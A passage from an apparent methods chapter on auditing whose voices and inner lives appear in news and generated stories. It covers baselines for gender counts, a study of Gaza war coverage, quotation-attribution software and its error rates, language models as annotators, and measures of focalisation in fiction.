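An audit's result depends on its baseline, the share that a group would have if nothing were wrong. For women, the obvious baseline is half, their share of the population. Another is their share of a profession, because a reporter who needs a lawyer can only choose among lawyers. Macharia and colleagues found that women were 25% of the legal professionals in the news. They compare this with International Bar Association research in 11 countries, which found that women were 47% of lawyers and 38% of senior lawyers. The news falls short of both figures, so the choice between them changes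 only the size of the gap.

They are less convincing when they say that reality can't explain 65% to 75% of gender inequality in the news. To get this figure, they scored each country on equality in its news and checked how closely the scores followed indices of equality in society. The indices accounted for only 25% to 35% of the variation between countries. This method can show whether more equal countries have more equal news, but not whether the news is less equal than society. If every newspaper gave women a share of coverage exactly 20 percentage points below their real share of jobs, the indices could account for all of the variation even though every newspaper was biased.

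The choice of baseline can also make a gap disappear. *Analysis of science journalism reveals gender and regional disparities in coverage* examined news and feature articles in the journal *Nature*. The researchers extracted the names of quoted scientists, inferred their gender and origin from names and pronouns, and compared them with the scientists who wrote *Nature*'s research papers. They concluded that the journalists quoted too many men, but that quotation was moving quickly towards parity.

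One of the study's peer reviewers pointed out that the first conclusion depends on which research authors the quotations are compared with. The first author of a paper is usually a junior scientist who did most of the work, while the last author usually leads the group. Men's share of quotations was higher than their share of first authors until 2017, but higher than their share of last authors only from 2005 to 2010. After 2018, women's share of quotations was higher than their share of last authors. Reporters who want comment on a paper often ring its senior author, which favours the comparison with last authors, but the first author may know the experiments better. Article type also affects the trend, because women had more of the quotations in *Nature*'s career features, a format that most newspapers don't have.

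The findings on name origin are firmer. Scientists with Celtic or English names received more quotations than their share of authorship would predict, and those with East Asian names received far fewer. The gap for East Asian names widened over time because their share of last authors rose faster than their share of quotations. Language and time zones might explain part of this, but names alone can't show whether they do, since a chemist with a Chinese surname may have spent her life in Ohio.

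### Individuals and crowds in the Gaza war

*Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) counts the groups that WACC's coders left out. The study covers 14,280 articles about the war in Gaza from the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English, from the year after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A language model found references to Israeli and Palestinian civilians and classified each as the story of an individual's hardship or as a reference to a group, such as a death toll.

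| Outlet | Individual stories per 100 group references, Israelis | Individual stories per 100 group references, Palestinians | Odds of an individual story, Palestinians compared with Israelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 16 | 8 | 41.3% lower |
| BBC | 20 | 12 | 14.7% lower |
| CNN | 13 | 9 | 28.7% lower |
| Al Jazeera English | 7 | 9 | no significant difference |

The last column comes from a regression for each outlet. If *p* is the probability that a reference is an individual story, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the model is

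log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*

where *x* is 1 for a Palestinian reference and 0 for an Israeli one. The number e^*b* is then the Palestinian odds divided by the Israeli odds, about 0.59 for the *New York Times*. The method allows for the fact that references in the same article tend to resemble each other. This makes a big difference for the BBC, where the raw ratios imply odds about 40% lower and the regression only 14.7%. Probably a modest number of articles with many individual stories about Israelis produced much of the BBC's raw gap.

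The baseline here is that both sides should have the same ratio of individual to group references. It doesn't depend on the amount of coverage or the number of deaths, so a reader can accept it without deciding how much coverage each side deserved. But it assumes that journalists had similar chances to tell individual stories from both sides, and they didn't. AlShebli and colleagues acknowledge that foreign reporters could enter Gaza only under Israeli military control but could interview hostages' families in Israel.

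The ratio can also fall because group references increase while the number of individual stories stays the same. Each article that repeats the latest death toll in Gaza, for example, adds a group reference to the Palestinian side. Al Jazeera's results are evidence against this being the full explanation, because its reporters covered the same rising toll and its ratios were similar for both sides. But an outlet with better access to families in Gaza would find more individual stories there, whatever its sympathies.

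AlShebli and colleagues judged the amount of coverage against a more contentious baseline, the number of casualties. By the end of the year there had been about 20 Palestinian casualties for each Israeli one. Al Jazeera published about eight stories on Palestinian casualties for each story on Israeli ones, while the three Western outlets published roughly equal numbers of each. AlShebli and colleagues call this "equalizing bias". They accept that casualties are a crude standard, because a sudden massacre attracts more attention than deaths that accumulate over months, and the first event in a war tends to stay prominent. But they argue that these effects can't explain near parity, particularly for children. At the *New York Times*, 51% of individual stories about children concerned Israelis, although 38 Israeli and about 14,000 Palestinian children had been killed.

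That is a strong argument that coverage didn't reflect the scale of the harm. Counting can't settle whether it should have, because that is a question about news values. Editors have never allotted space in proportion to deaths, and they had a reason to return to the October attack because there were hostages whose fate was still unknown.

One experiment removed differences in access by giving every participant the same information. Participants played journalists covering an invented war and read profiles of 50 dead civilians, 10 from the stronger country and 40 from the weaker. Each chose 10 to write about, so a random choice would include an average of two from the stronger country. Participants who worked for an outlet in the stronger country chose an average of 3.7 civilians from that country, while those who worked for an outlet in the weaker country chose 1.8. This suggests that loyalty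 alone can shift the choice, though not as far as the parity found in the Western outlets.

AlShebli and colleagues also built a weekly baseline for how often each outlet should mention each side's victim numbers. Expected attention to Palestinian casualties falls each week to 60% of the previous week's level, and attention to Israeli casualties falls to 80%. After four weeks, 13% of the expected attention remains for Palestinians and 41% for Israelis. The BBC's share of Palestinian numbers still fell 31 points short of the baseline on average, compared with 13 for Al Jazeera, even though these rates favour continued coverage of Israelis. These gaps need caution because the published formula sets the starting value for each side as a multiple of the outlet's own mentions of that side, while the description says to use casualties. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the baseline is partly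 based on the same coverage it is used to assess.

None of these measures shows whether the people in a story get to speak. One of the study's examples of an individual story gives the name and age of a woman who was visiting a kibbutz when attackers murdered her husband, but includes nothing she said. AlShebli and colleagues also scored how vividly each story conveyed emotion, and concluded that stories about individual Palestinians were on average no less vivid than those about Israelis. But they added up the scores for each side within an article, so a side's total depends on how many stories it received as well as how vivid each one was. Two mildly emotional stories (2 + 2), for example, score higher than one extremely emotional story (3).

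In their count of sources, the two American outlets named a source for Palestinian victim numbers nearly twice as often as for Israeli ones, and the BBC did so three times as often. But the outlets often attributed the Palestinian numbers to the "Hamas-run health ministry", a phrase that invites doubt, while they stated most Israeli numbers as fact. An audit that only counts sources could miss this difference and record the extra attributions as more voice for the Palestinian side.

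## How can software find quotations and identify the speakers?

Dorn and colleagues could study more than 66,000 articles about Covid-19 because programs found the quotations. Auditors of generated text need the same help, since they may have to compare thousands of outputs. These programs work in steps, and an error at one step often causes another later. Here is an invented paragraph to try the steps on.

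> Irene Maddox left Marsh Lane on Tuesday with her daughter, Carol Maddox. She said that the boiler had failed in January. "I put the rent in a separate account every month," Ms Maddox recalled. "We were freezing." Robin Sousa, a tenant from Porto, said that his children had slept in their coats. Paul Ashby, the council's housing officer, called the flats "unsafe". "We offered every family a room."

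A careful reader would find three quotations from Irene Maddox, one from Sousa and two from Ashby. To get the same result, a program has to do six things.

1. Find the quotations. Quotation marks reveal the direct ones. For indirect quotations the program needs a parse, which is a map of how the words in a sentence depend on each other. The parse shows that "the boiler had failed in January" is the content of what somebody said. A likely error is to drop "unsafe", because a single word in quotation marks is often a title or an ironic phrase.
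2. Find the reporting verb, which connects the words to a speaker. A program with a short list of such verbs might know "said" but not "recalled", and would then have no speaker for the sentence about the rent.
3. Resolve the pronouns, a task known as coreference resolution. "She" is Irene, but Carol's name is closer and Carol is also a woman, so the program may choose her.
4. Merge the names. "Irene Maddox" and "Ms Maddox" are the same person here, but "Ms Maddox" could just as well match Carol.
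5. Assign each quotation to a speaker. "We offered every family a room" has no reporting verb of its own, and a common rule gives it to the last person who spoke. That should be Ashby. But if the program has already dropped "unsafe", the last speaker it has on record is Sousa, and a tenant appears to be making the council's offer.
6. Link the speaker to a group. Programs usually look up a first name to guess gender. Robin can be a man's or a woman's name, so the program may count Sousa as a woman despite "his children".

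If each step were right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps were unrelated, the program would get every step right for only about 74% of quotations.

### Two Canadian trackers

*The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the programs that Dorn and colleagues used. Every day it collects articles from seven English-language Canadian news sites and updates a public count of the men and women quoted in them. Its developers wrote rules to find quotations in parsed sentences instead of training a program on examples, because they thought too few labelled examples of reported speech existed. Another program picks out people's names and groups the expressions that refer to the same person, such as "Justin Trudeau", "Mr. Trudeau" and "he". Web services then look up the gender associated with the first name or, for public figures, the full name. If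 the speaker is given as "she" and the software can't connect the pronoun to a name, it ignores the quotation.

Soumah, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Radar de Parité*, built a French version for six Canadian outlets. They added a rule for phrases with *selon* ("according to") and used titles such as *Madame* to help identify gender. They also had to write their own French rules for coreference, which means working out who a pronoun or noun refers to. The program searches back only five sentences for a pronoun and three for a noun, so it can fail to identify a speaker whose name came earlier.

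Both teams tested their software on articles that people had marked by hand, 98 in English and 54 in French. They counted a quotation as found if the software captured at least 30% of it.

| What the researchers checked | Gender Gap Tracker | Radar de Parité |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real quotations found | 82.7% | 79.5% |
| Share of reported quotations that were real | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Correct reporting verb, for quotations found | 91.8% | 90.9% |
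| Correct words for the speaker, for quotations found | 86.0% | 80.4% |
| Share of quoted women found | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Share of quoted men found | 76.5% | 58.7% |
| Share of reported women who were correct | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of reported men who were correct | 87.7% | 96.0% |

Software loses the most accuracy after it has found the quotation. Even when Soumah and colleagues gave the French program the correct words referring to each speaker, it linked only 66.6% of them to the right person. Some errors happened to produce a correct result. In one article, the program mistook the pronoun *il* for a speaker and linked it to Tom Lanneau. Lanneau was quoted elsewhere in the article as "the professor", but the program had missed that.

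For an audit, the difference in error rates between women and men matters more than the overall error rate. Torabi Asr and colleagues noticed that the Tracker missed more women than men, so they checked the 100 most-quoted men and women in each month. The software had the wrong gender for only 0.1% of the quotations. But the people they checked are mostly politicians and other public figures, whose names are easy to look up, and the check can't detect people whom the software missed altogether.

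The true size of the gap is also uncertain, and it could well be smaller than 12 points. For the comparison by hand, the researchers chose articles in which the software had counted fewer than 30% women. This favours articles where the software had missed some women, so it would look worse at finding them than it usually is. The published counts also imply that the software found about 72% of quoted women, not 64.6%, although those counts look too high for 98 articles.

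In the two years from October 2018, women made up 29% of the people quoted in the English-language outlets. Their share rose from 27% to 31%, partly because many of Canada's public health officers were women and the pandemic put them in the news. According to Poynter (2021), it stayed around 30% in 2021, even during a federal election in which men led all the major parties. Soumah and colleagues found a share of 28.3% in 282,512 French-language articles from October 2021 to December 2022, ranging from 25.2% at the *Journal de Montréal* to 32.9% at Radio-Canada.

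Torabi Asr and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from their monthly lists of the most-quoted people. Over two years the lists included 1,091 different women and 731 different men, and the researchers infer that Canadians hear from more women but hear from men more often. But every list had exactly 100 places for women, so the larger number shows only that the women listed changed more from month to month. The lists do show that reporters quoted the leading men far more often, with 140,156 quotations to the leading women's 55,149.

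### Correcting for unequal recall

A program that misses one group's quotations more often than another's can create a false gap in how often the groups are quoted. Suppose two groups each have 100 real quotations in a set of stories. If the program finds 90% of the first group's quotations and 75% of the second's, the second group's share appears to be 75 / (90 + 75), or 45.5%, when it is 50%.

The correction is to divide each count by its recall, the share of real quotations that the program finds:

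90 / 0.90 = 100 and 75 / 0.75 = 100

This works only if the program never reports a false quotation and the auditor has estimated recall well. If there are false positives, the auditor also needs the precision *P*, the share of reported quotations that are real. With *C* for the reported count and *R* for recall, the estimate of the true number is

*N* = *C* × *P* / *R*

The French results show why precision matters. Women were 24.7% of the people quoted in the hand-marked articles, and the software reported 24.5%, even though it missed half of the women. The share was still close because the software also counted some men as women. It may have done so because it used one table of names for both languages, and Jean is usually a woman's name in English and a man's in French. For every 100 women actually quoted, it reported about 60, some of them wrong, and for every 100 men, about 61. Dividing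 by recall alone would change the women's share to 27.6% and make the estimate worse, while the full formula gives 24.8%.

Applying the same formula to the English Tracker's 29% gives about 34%. This is only a rough upper guess, because the Tracker's recall for women is uncertain. But men would still have nearly twice as many quotations as women, so unequal recall can't account for the main finding. A five-point difference between two groups in generated stories would be much less certain.

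### Guessing race from a name

*DIANES* (Shang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit that reporters can use while they write. Its WordPress plugin lists the quotations in a draft, with each speaker's name, title, organisation, and probable gender and race, and charts the proportions.

The toolkit identified the correct speaker for 92% of the quotations in mainstream articles about homelessness and 86% in a sample from a collection of fake news. For titles such as "housing officer", its accuracy was 80% and 67%, respectively. It drops quotations of fewer than five words, so it would lose "We were freezing." This rule could matter in an audit if one group in a model's stories speaks mostly in short exclamations and another in full explanations.

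Shang and colleagues trained a program on names from the US census to guess a person's race. It splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters and calculates a probability for each of six categories. It was right for 81% of the names in a test set, or 82% when it only had to separate White from non-White. They acknowledge that it did noticeably worse on some minority groups, because it had fewer examples to learn from, but they don't give separate figures. High overall accuracy can hide poor results for minority groups. If 80% of the names belonged to White people, a program that labelled everyone White would be right 80% of the time and would never find a minority speaker.

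### Language models as annotators

An auditor can ask a language model to list every quotation and its speaker instead of writing rules for each step. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and the journalist Bette Dam are testing this in a project called Unheard. Dam reported from Kabul for years and concluded that coverage of the war in Afghanistan relied too much on officials. She and her team marked every quotation in 1,500 articles from the *New York Times* and the Associated Press and found that nearly 70% of the sources came from elite circles, mostly governments.

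In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* reported how seven models did on 20 of these articles: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.0. The prompt defined direct and paraphrased quotations and gave examples of each. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, each with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94%. Citron, the BBC's quotation finder, had reached only about 60%, but on different articles. The 94% may be somewhat high, because the team improved its prompt in several rounds and seems to have used the same 20 articles throughout. Those articles also all concern one war, and official sources are common in them.

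Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, set a harder task. A model had to find each statement that a journalist attributed to a source and give the source's type, name, title and justification. The justification is whatever tells readers why the source is in the story, for example that the source used to be homeless. The five types of source were named people, named organisations, documents, anonymous sources and unnamed groups of people. The test used 34 articles with 557 attributed statements.

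| Model | Statements found | Type correct | Name correct | Title correct | Justification correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 80.3% | 37.3% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.4% | 78.7% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 27.8% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 77.9% | 36.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.2% | 76.8% | 71.9% | 71.8% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.9% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 80.8% | 23.7% | 30.1% |
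| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.7% | 74.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 15.7% | 26.0% |

The middle four columns cover only the statements that a model found, so Claude's 88.5% for type leaves out the 45% of statements it missed. Inventing a source also doesn't lower a model's score, because Vincent and colleagues divided the number of matches by the number of real statements and did not measure precision.

These results look much worse than those from Unheard, but the difference doesn't measure how much models improved between the two tests. Vincent and colleagues also counted documents and organisations as sources, and the models often made mistakes when a document quoted a person. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were in both tests, which would allow a direct comparison, but *Columbia Journalism Review* gave exact scores only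 for the two best models.

None of the five types fits a single unnamed speaker who never asked for anonymity, such as the tenant in "One tenant said that the lift was out of order". This gap matters a great deal for generated text. Vincent and colleagues suggest adding a type for unnamed individuals. They also note that most of the sources in their sample were named people and organisations, so a model could do well overall and still be bad at recognising unnamed groups.

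Neither test compared a model's accuracy across groups of speakers. If refugees seldom spoke in the articles, a model could find nearly every official, miss a third of the refugees, and still score an F1 of 94%.

### Speech in novels

Stories pose problems that are rare in news articles. Two characters may talk for a page without a single "she said", and quotation marks may enclose thoughts or be missing from speech.

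*NightmareDiscourseBench* (Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh, 2026) collects passages of about 3,000 words from 12 novels, chosen as the most likely to confuse software. Annotators marked direct speech, direct thought and embedded text such as letters, and put doubtful cases such as ironic quotation marks in a fourth category. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) uses no quotation marks for speech, so a program that depends on them finds no dialogue there. In Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, the narrator puts "the thing" in quotation marks to mock New York society, though nobody is speaking.

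Carroll and colleagues tested only BookNLP, a popular program for analysing fiction that finds speech by its quotation marks. Its average F1 was 0.77 on their passages and 0.88 on LitBank, an older collection of openings from novels. They did not test a chatbot-style language model, though they are developing a method based on one. A generated story with modern punctuation should be easier to analyse than *Pamela*, but their distinction between speech and thought still matters for an audit. If a program counts a frightened tenant's thoughts as speech because they are in quotation marks, the audit will record a silent character as a speaker.

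Finding the speech is only half of the work. The most recent result for finding the speaker comes from Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*. They used an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors instead of continuing it. A small network then calculates a score *s*(*q*, *m*) for each pairing of a quotation *q* with a mention *m* of a character, such as "Maddox" or "she". During training, the program adjusts itself to increase

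Σ_{*m* in *G*} e^{*s*(*q*, *m*)} / Σ_{*m* in *M*} e^{*s*(*q*, *m*)}

where *M* contains all the mentions in the passage and *G* only those that refer to the true speaker. The fraction is close to 1 when the right mentions have much higher scores than the others.

Earlier programs identified the speaker of one quotation at a time. Michel and colleagues' program scores all the quotations in a passage together, which helps it keep track of characters over longer stretches of text. On 22 classic English novels, it named the right speaker for 94.5% of quotations, compared with 92.6% when it scored them one by one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 89.8% and took more than 1,000 times as long. That model is small by current standards, so this result doesn't show that the program would beat the best chatbots.

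Accuracy was 99.3% when the narrator named the speaker ("Maddox cried"), 95.5% when the narrator used a pronoun or description ("she said") and 89.3% when the narrator gave no indication. In many stories, most lines in a quick conversation would fall into that last group.

These figures apply only when the program has a correct list of the characters, and only to characters whom the novel mentions at least ten times, so a tenant who says one sentence and leaves would not count. On passages from LitBank, without a list of characters, the new program scored 77.5 out of 100 on a different measure, and BookNLP scored 68.1. An auditor of generated stories would normally have no list either.

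### Why generated text needs its own sample

Accuracy figures from Canadian newspapers or Victorian novels do not apply to stories written by a language model. Software does well on news partly because the speakers are real people. It can look up Justin Trudeau's full name and correct an error once for all later articles. An invented character like Robin Sousa has no existing record to look up.

Names can cause systematic errors. If a model calls half of its Portuguese tenants Maria Silva, one mistake in the name table affects hundreds of stories in the same direction and will not average out. Soumah and colleagues also found that their software never recognised some rarer names as people. This matters in a group swap because the names change with the group. If a model gives Scottish and Portuguese tenants the same number of quotations but the software recognises more of the Scottish names,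 the audit will show a voice asymmetry caused only by the software.

Unnamed speakers are a bigger problem. A story may contain "a tenant whispered" or "the villagers agreed", and software that connects quotations to names will often miss these speakers. The French program keeps some of them, such as "a nurse", but both Canadian teams tested their software against lists of people's names, so their recall figures show little about how well it finds unnamed speakers. If a model tends to leave one group nameless, the software will undercount that group's speech most.

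Generated text is easier to analyze in one respect. DIANES guesses ethnicity from surnames, but here the auditor wrote the prompt and already knows that the tenants are Portuguese. The program only has to decide whether a speaker is a tenant or somebody else, such as the housing officer.

To measure the software's errors, the auditor should draw outputs at random from each version of the prompt and have two people mark every quotation and speaker, including unnamed speakers. The auditor should avoid choosing outputs based on what the software found in them, which is how the sample for the Gender Gap Tracker was chosen. The auditor should then calculate precision and recall separately for each group.

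The sample also has to be large enough. If it contains 100 quotations from one group and the software finds 75, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 66% to 84%. In the worked example, this would put the corrected count for the second group between about 90 and 113, a range too wide to detect a modest difference. With 400 quotations, the interval narrows to roughly 71% to 79%. Both intervals are too narrow, because quotations in the same story tend to share the same errors.

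An easier check can show whether names are part of the problem. The auditor takes a finished story, replaces Sousa with Maddox throughout and runs the software again. The characters still speak the same amount, so any change in the number of quotations the software reports is its own error.

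## How can a person's inner life on the page be measured?

Even a perfect count of quotations leaves out what characters think and feel but don't say. A tenant might walk downstairs in silence while the narrator describes her deciding how to tell her daughter that they have nowhere to go. Readers would know her far better than they know a neighbour who only says that the lift is out of order.

Researchers have several ways to measure a person's inner life on the page, from counting words to the harder task of judging a whole passage.

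### One morning told three ways

Focalisation is the choice of whose perception and knowledge the narration follows. The French literary theorist Gérard Genette, who introduced the term, distinguished three kinds. In external focalisation, the narrator reports only what an onlooker could observe:

> A woman carried a box down the stairs at Marsh Lane. She stopped by the boiler cupboard, touched the door and went on to the van. A man in a council jacket wrote on a clipboard.

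In internal focalisation, the narration keeps to what one character perceives, knows and feels:

> Irene Maddox carried the last box down. The boiler cupboard still had its padlock on, and she wondered whether anybody had ever looked inside. The man from the council was writing again. He would not look at her.

In zero focalisation, the narrator knows everything, including what each person is thinking:

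> Irene Maddox carried the last box down and wondered whether anybody had ever looked at the boiler. Paul Ashby hated these mornings and pretended to write so he would not have to face her. Neither knew that the owner had sold the building in May.

Nobody speaks in any of the three versions, so counting quotations doesn't distinguish them. Counting first-person narration doesn't either, because the second version stays inside Maddox's head without her narrating it. *FocalLens* (Alam, Rahman and Hoque, 2026), a tool that charts focalisation scene by scene, keeps the narrator and the perceiver separate for this reason. In its example, a third-person narrator describes the guilt a woman called Samantha feels as she looks at a broken vase, but the guilt is still Samantha's.

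An auditor also has to record whose thoughts the narration reports. A version that followed Ashby's thoughts would also be internal focalisation, but it would again show Maddox only from the outside, as a woman with a box.

### Verbs and their subjects

The simplest measure counts verbs such as "think", "want" and "remember" whose grammatical subject is the person. "She wondered whether anybody had ever looked inside" adds one to Maddox's count. The program has to parse the sentence to find the subject and use coreference resolution to connect "she" to Maddox, as it does for quotations.

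A typical error comes from sentences like "She is believed to be staying with her sister." The grammatical subject is "she" and the verb is "believe", but somebody else holds the belief. A program that ignores this would credit Maddox with a thought, when the sentence only reports a guess about where she is. Excluding passive verbs fixes this error, but not the one in "Ashby said that she wanted a bigger flat", where "she" is the subject of "wanted" but Ashby attributes the wish to her. An auditor should therefore count separately the thoughts attributed to a person by the narrator, by the person herself and by other people.

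### Thoughts without a thinking verb

Writers often present a thought without any verb for thinking. The computer scientist Janyce Wiebe, in *Tracking Point of View in Narrative* (1994), dealt with this by analysing private states, which outsiders can't observe or verify. A private state has an experiencer, an attitude and usually an object. Her example is "Zoe was angry at Joe. Where was he?" The first sentence is a private-state report, because it names the experiencer (Zoe), the attitude (anger) and the object (Joe). The second is what Wiebe calls a represented thought. It contains only the object of the thought, and readers must infer that Zoe is the one wondering.

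A program that mistakes a character's thought for the narrator's statement can get the facts of the story wrong as well as the character's mind. Wiebe quotes the sentence "This was David's boy" from a novel in which the child is a girl named Casey. It expresses the thought of a character who has mistaken her for a boy.

Wiebe examined passages from more than forty novels and short stories and wrote rules for when an author starts, continues or resumes a character's point of view. For example, if a sentence describes an action in the past progressive and follows a character's thought in the same paragraph, it usually continues that character's point of view. By this rule, "The man from the council was writing again" belongs to Maddox, which seems right. But the rules depend on earlier sentences, so one mistake can cause others in the next few sentences. They also cover only third-person fiction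 whose narrator has no opinions. Wiebe found represented thoughts in newspapers too, but they are harder to identify there because a question might be the reporter's own.

### Who has power over whom

One of Mendelsohn and colleagues' measures of agency used scores for verbs. Maarten Sap and colleagues published such scores in 2017 for both power, meaning control over others in the event, and agency, meaning acting with intention or initiative.

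Riveter, a program from 2023, applies such scores to whole texts. It parses each sentence, matches pronouns to names and extracts triples of an agent, a verb and a theme, which is the person or thing the verb acts on. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's accounts of wars, used this method and gave the agent and theme of each verb a score of +1, 0 or −1. In "The bailiffs evicted Maddox", the bailiffs would presumably get +1 for power and Maddox −1. Riveter reports only an average for each person, so a score near zero could mean that someone never gains or loses power, or that they do both equally often.

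Errors usually come from verbs whose meaning depends on context. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), a study of online #MeToo stories, discusses the verb "push", which has one fixed score in the older lexicons even though a person can push a bailiff or push for repairs. The study therefore scored people instead of verbs, using embeddings that change with the surrounding words.

Even perfect power and agency scores would not measure inner life. In "The tenants stormed the council office", the tenants have plenty of agency, but readers don't learn why they did it.

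### Asking a model whose perspective it is

A language model can label focalisation directly. *Says Who?* (Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 256 paragraphs from 16 Stephen King novels. The prompt for the larger models was zero-shot, so it defined the three kinds of focalisation but contained no labelled examples.

Three people also labelled each paragraph, and often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

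α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.55 for the first 96 paragraphs and 0.65 for the rest, after Hicke and colleagues added a rule that speech in quotation marks counts as external. One of the three annotators also changed, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement. Phrases such as "Trisha could see more slash-marks" were particularly hard to classify, because an onlooker could have seen the marks too. The annotators eventually decided to call a passage internal if a word like "saw" or "heard" tied the perception to a character.

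The table compares the F1 scores of the two best open and closed models with those of a simple statistical program that used only word frequencies and was trained on 300 labelled paragraphs.

| | Internal | External | Zero | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 84.8% | 36.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 73.9% | 13.0% | 79.0% |
| Word frequencies | 81.2% | 62.9% | 0% | 71.8% |

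These models date from 2024, so their scores are not an estimate of what current models can do. GPT-4o scored 84.8% overall despite its poor result on zero focalisation, because that category was rare and the overall score gives more weight to common ones. That weakness would matter in an audit, because an auditor would want to find a narrator who enters both Ashby's mind and Maddox's. The word-frequency program did surprisingly well on internal focalisation, so vocabulary must reveal much of it.

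I think two of the study's choices are reasonable for novels but would cause problems in an audit. The study counts quoted speech as external, so a story would look less inward if a tenant described her fears at length in quotation marks. The model also answered only "internal", "external" or "zero", without naming the character, so an auditor should ask for the name as well.

### Rating a passage from 1 to 5

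Most passages show a mind to some degree, which a choice between three labels doesn't capture. Johnson, Ash and colleagues used rating scales instead in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (June 2026). They studied three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion words and pieces of words for training language models.

One of their scales measures internal cognition. A passage gets 1 if it doesn't mention what a character thinks, believes, reasons or wants, 3 if thoughts contribute to it without dominating, and 5 if a character's thinking dominates the whole passage. Emotion and focalisation have their own scales. A passage saying that Maddox stopped paying because nobody had repaired the boiler might get 3 for cognition and 1 for emotion, since it gives her reason but not how she felt.

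People rated 400 passages. Johnson and colleagues then had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate 25,000 more, and trained a much smaller program called NarraBERT to imitate Gemma. NarraBERT rated about 13 million. Agreement, again measured by alpha, was good at every stage:

| Scale | Between people | Gemma and people | NarraBERT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focalisation | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
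| Cognition | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The columns cover different passages, so small differences between them mean little. On cognition, NarraBERT's ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.6 points on average, about as much as two people's ratings differed from each other. But one of the researchers supplied the ratings that both programs had to match, so the programs may partly have matched one person's taste.

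Focalisation and cognition had a correlation of 0.82 across the collection, so each accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other (0.82² = 0.67). Some of this overlap may come from the method, because Gemma rated both in a single response and the focalisation scale refers to a character's inner life. Measuring only one of them could miss the difference in a story that follows everything a guard sees through a window but never gives him a thought.

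These ratings apply to a whole passage rather than to each person in it, which is the most likely source of error in an audit. A story about tenants could get a 5 for cognition even if Ashby does all the thinking. Auditors would have to adapt the scales to rate each character separately.

Average scores for focalisation, emotion and cognition were close to 1, even though Johnson and colleagues had deliberately chosen more narrative passages than the collection normally contains. If an auditor used these scales on short news reports, nearly every report might score 1 whatever the group, and the audit would then be unable to detect differences between groups. Passages on crime and law scored high for conflict but quite low for focalisation. The eviction report in which only Ashby speaks shows the same pattern. Johnson and colleagues did not test whether models learn this way of writing about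 disputes from their training text.

### Protagonist, witness or neither

A person who says "I" may be describing what happened to somebody else, so first-person accounts of one's own experience need to be distinguished from those of another person's. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (October 2026), Gunturi, Mun and colleagues coded this distinction in 1,312 Reddit comments, each of which told a story that challenged a racial stereotype.

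The storyteller was the protagonist in 60% of the comments, a witness in 13% and absent from the events in 14%. Most of the others told a story within a story (9%) or described a hypothetical case (3%). In the study's examples, a Black diner ignored by a waiter is a protagonist, and a waiter who watched colleagues ignore Black families is a witness. Both write "I", so a count of first-person narration would put them in the same category, even though the families in the witness's story are only spoken about.

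The storyteller's position varied with the stereotype. Storytellers were protagonists in 64% of the stories that answered cultural stereotypes and absent from 11%. For stereotypes about crime, the figures were 40% and 37%, though from only 83 stories. All of these percentages need some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. Gunturi and colleagues found substantial agreement between the model and human annotators on whether a comment was a counter-story, but they report no agreement figure for the storyteller's position.

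### Feeling and planning in Nazi propaganda

Any of these methods could produce a single score for inner life, but a study of how Nazi propagandists wrote about Jews provides the best argument against doing that. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) tested two accounts of dehumanisation. If denying people a mind makes it easier to kill them, words for mental states should have become rarer in text about Jews before the Holocaust. If perpetrators instead kill people because they believe them to be malicious, as critics such as Over suggest, these words should not have declined consistently.

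The researchers used English translations of 140 pieces of propaganda from November 1927 to April 1945. One of them read the archive and extracted every passage about Jews, 57,011 words in all. A program calculated what percentage of each month's words belonged to a dictionary of 326 mental-state terms. The dictionary covers the two dimensions of mind perception, experience (terms such as "hurt" and "enjoy") and agency (terms such as "plan" and "think").

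Landry and colleagues dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians. They fitted this equation to each kind of word:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*A* + *e*

Here *y* is the percentage of words in month *t*, *E* is 0 before July 1941 and 1 from then on, *A* is the number of months since the start, and *e* is random variation. So *b*₁ is the monthly trend before the Holocaust, *b*₂ is the jump at its start, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. To check whether Nazi writing had changed in general, they ran the same analysis on the parts of the propaganda that were not about Jews. In the table, an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

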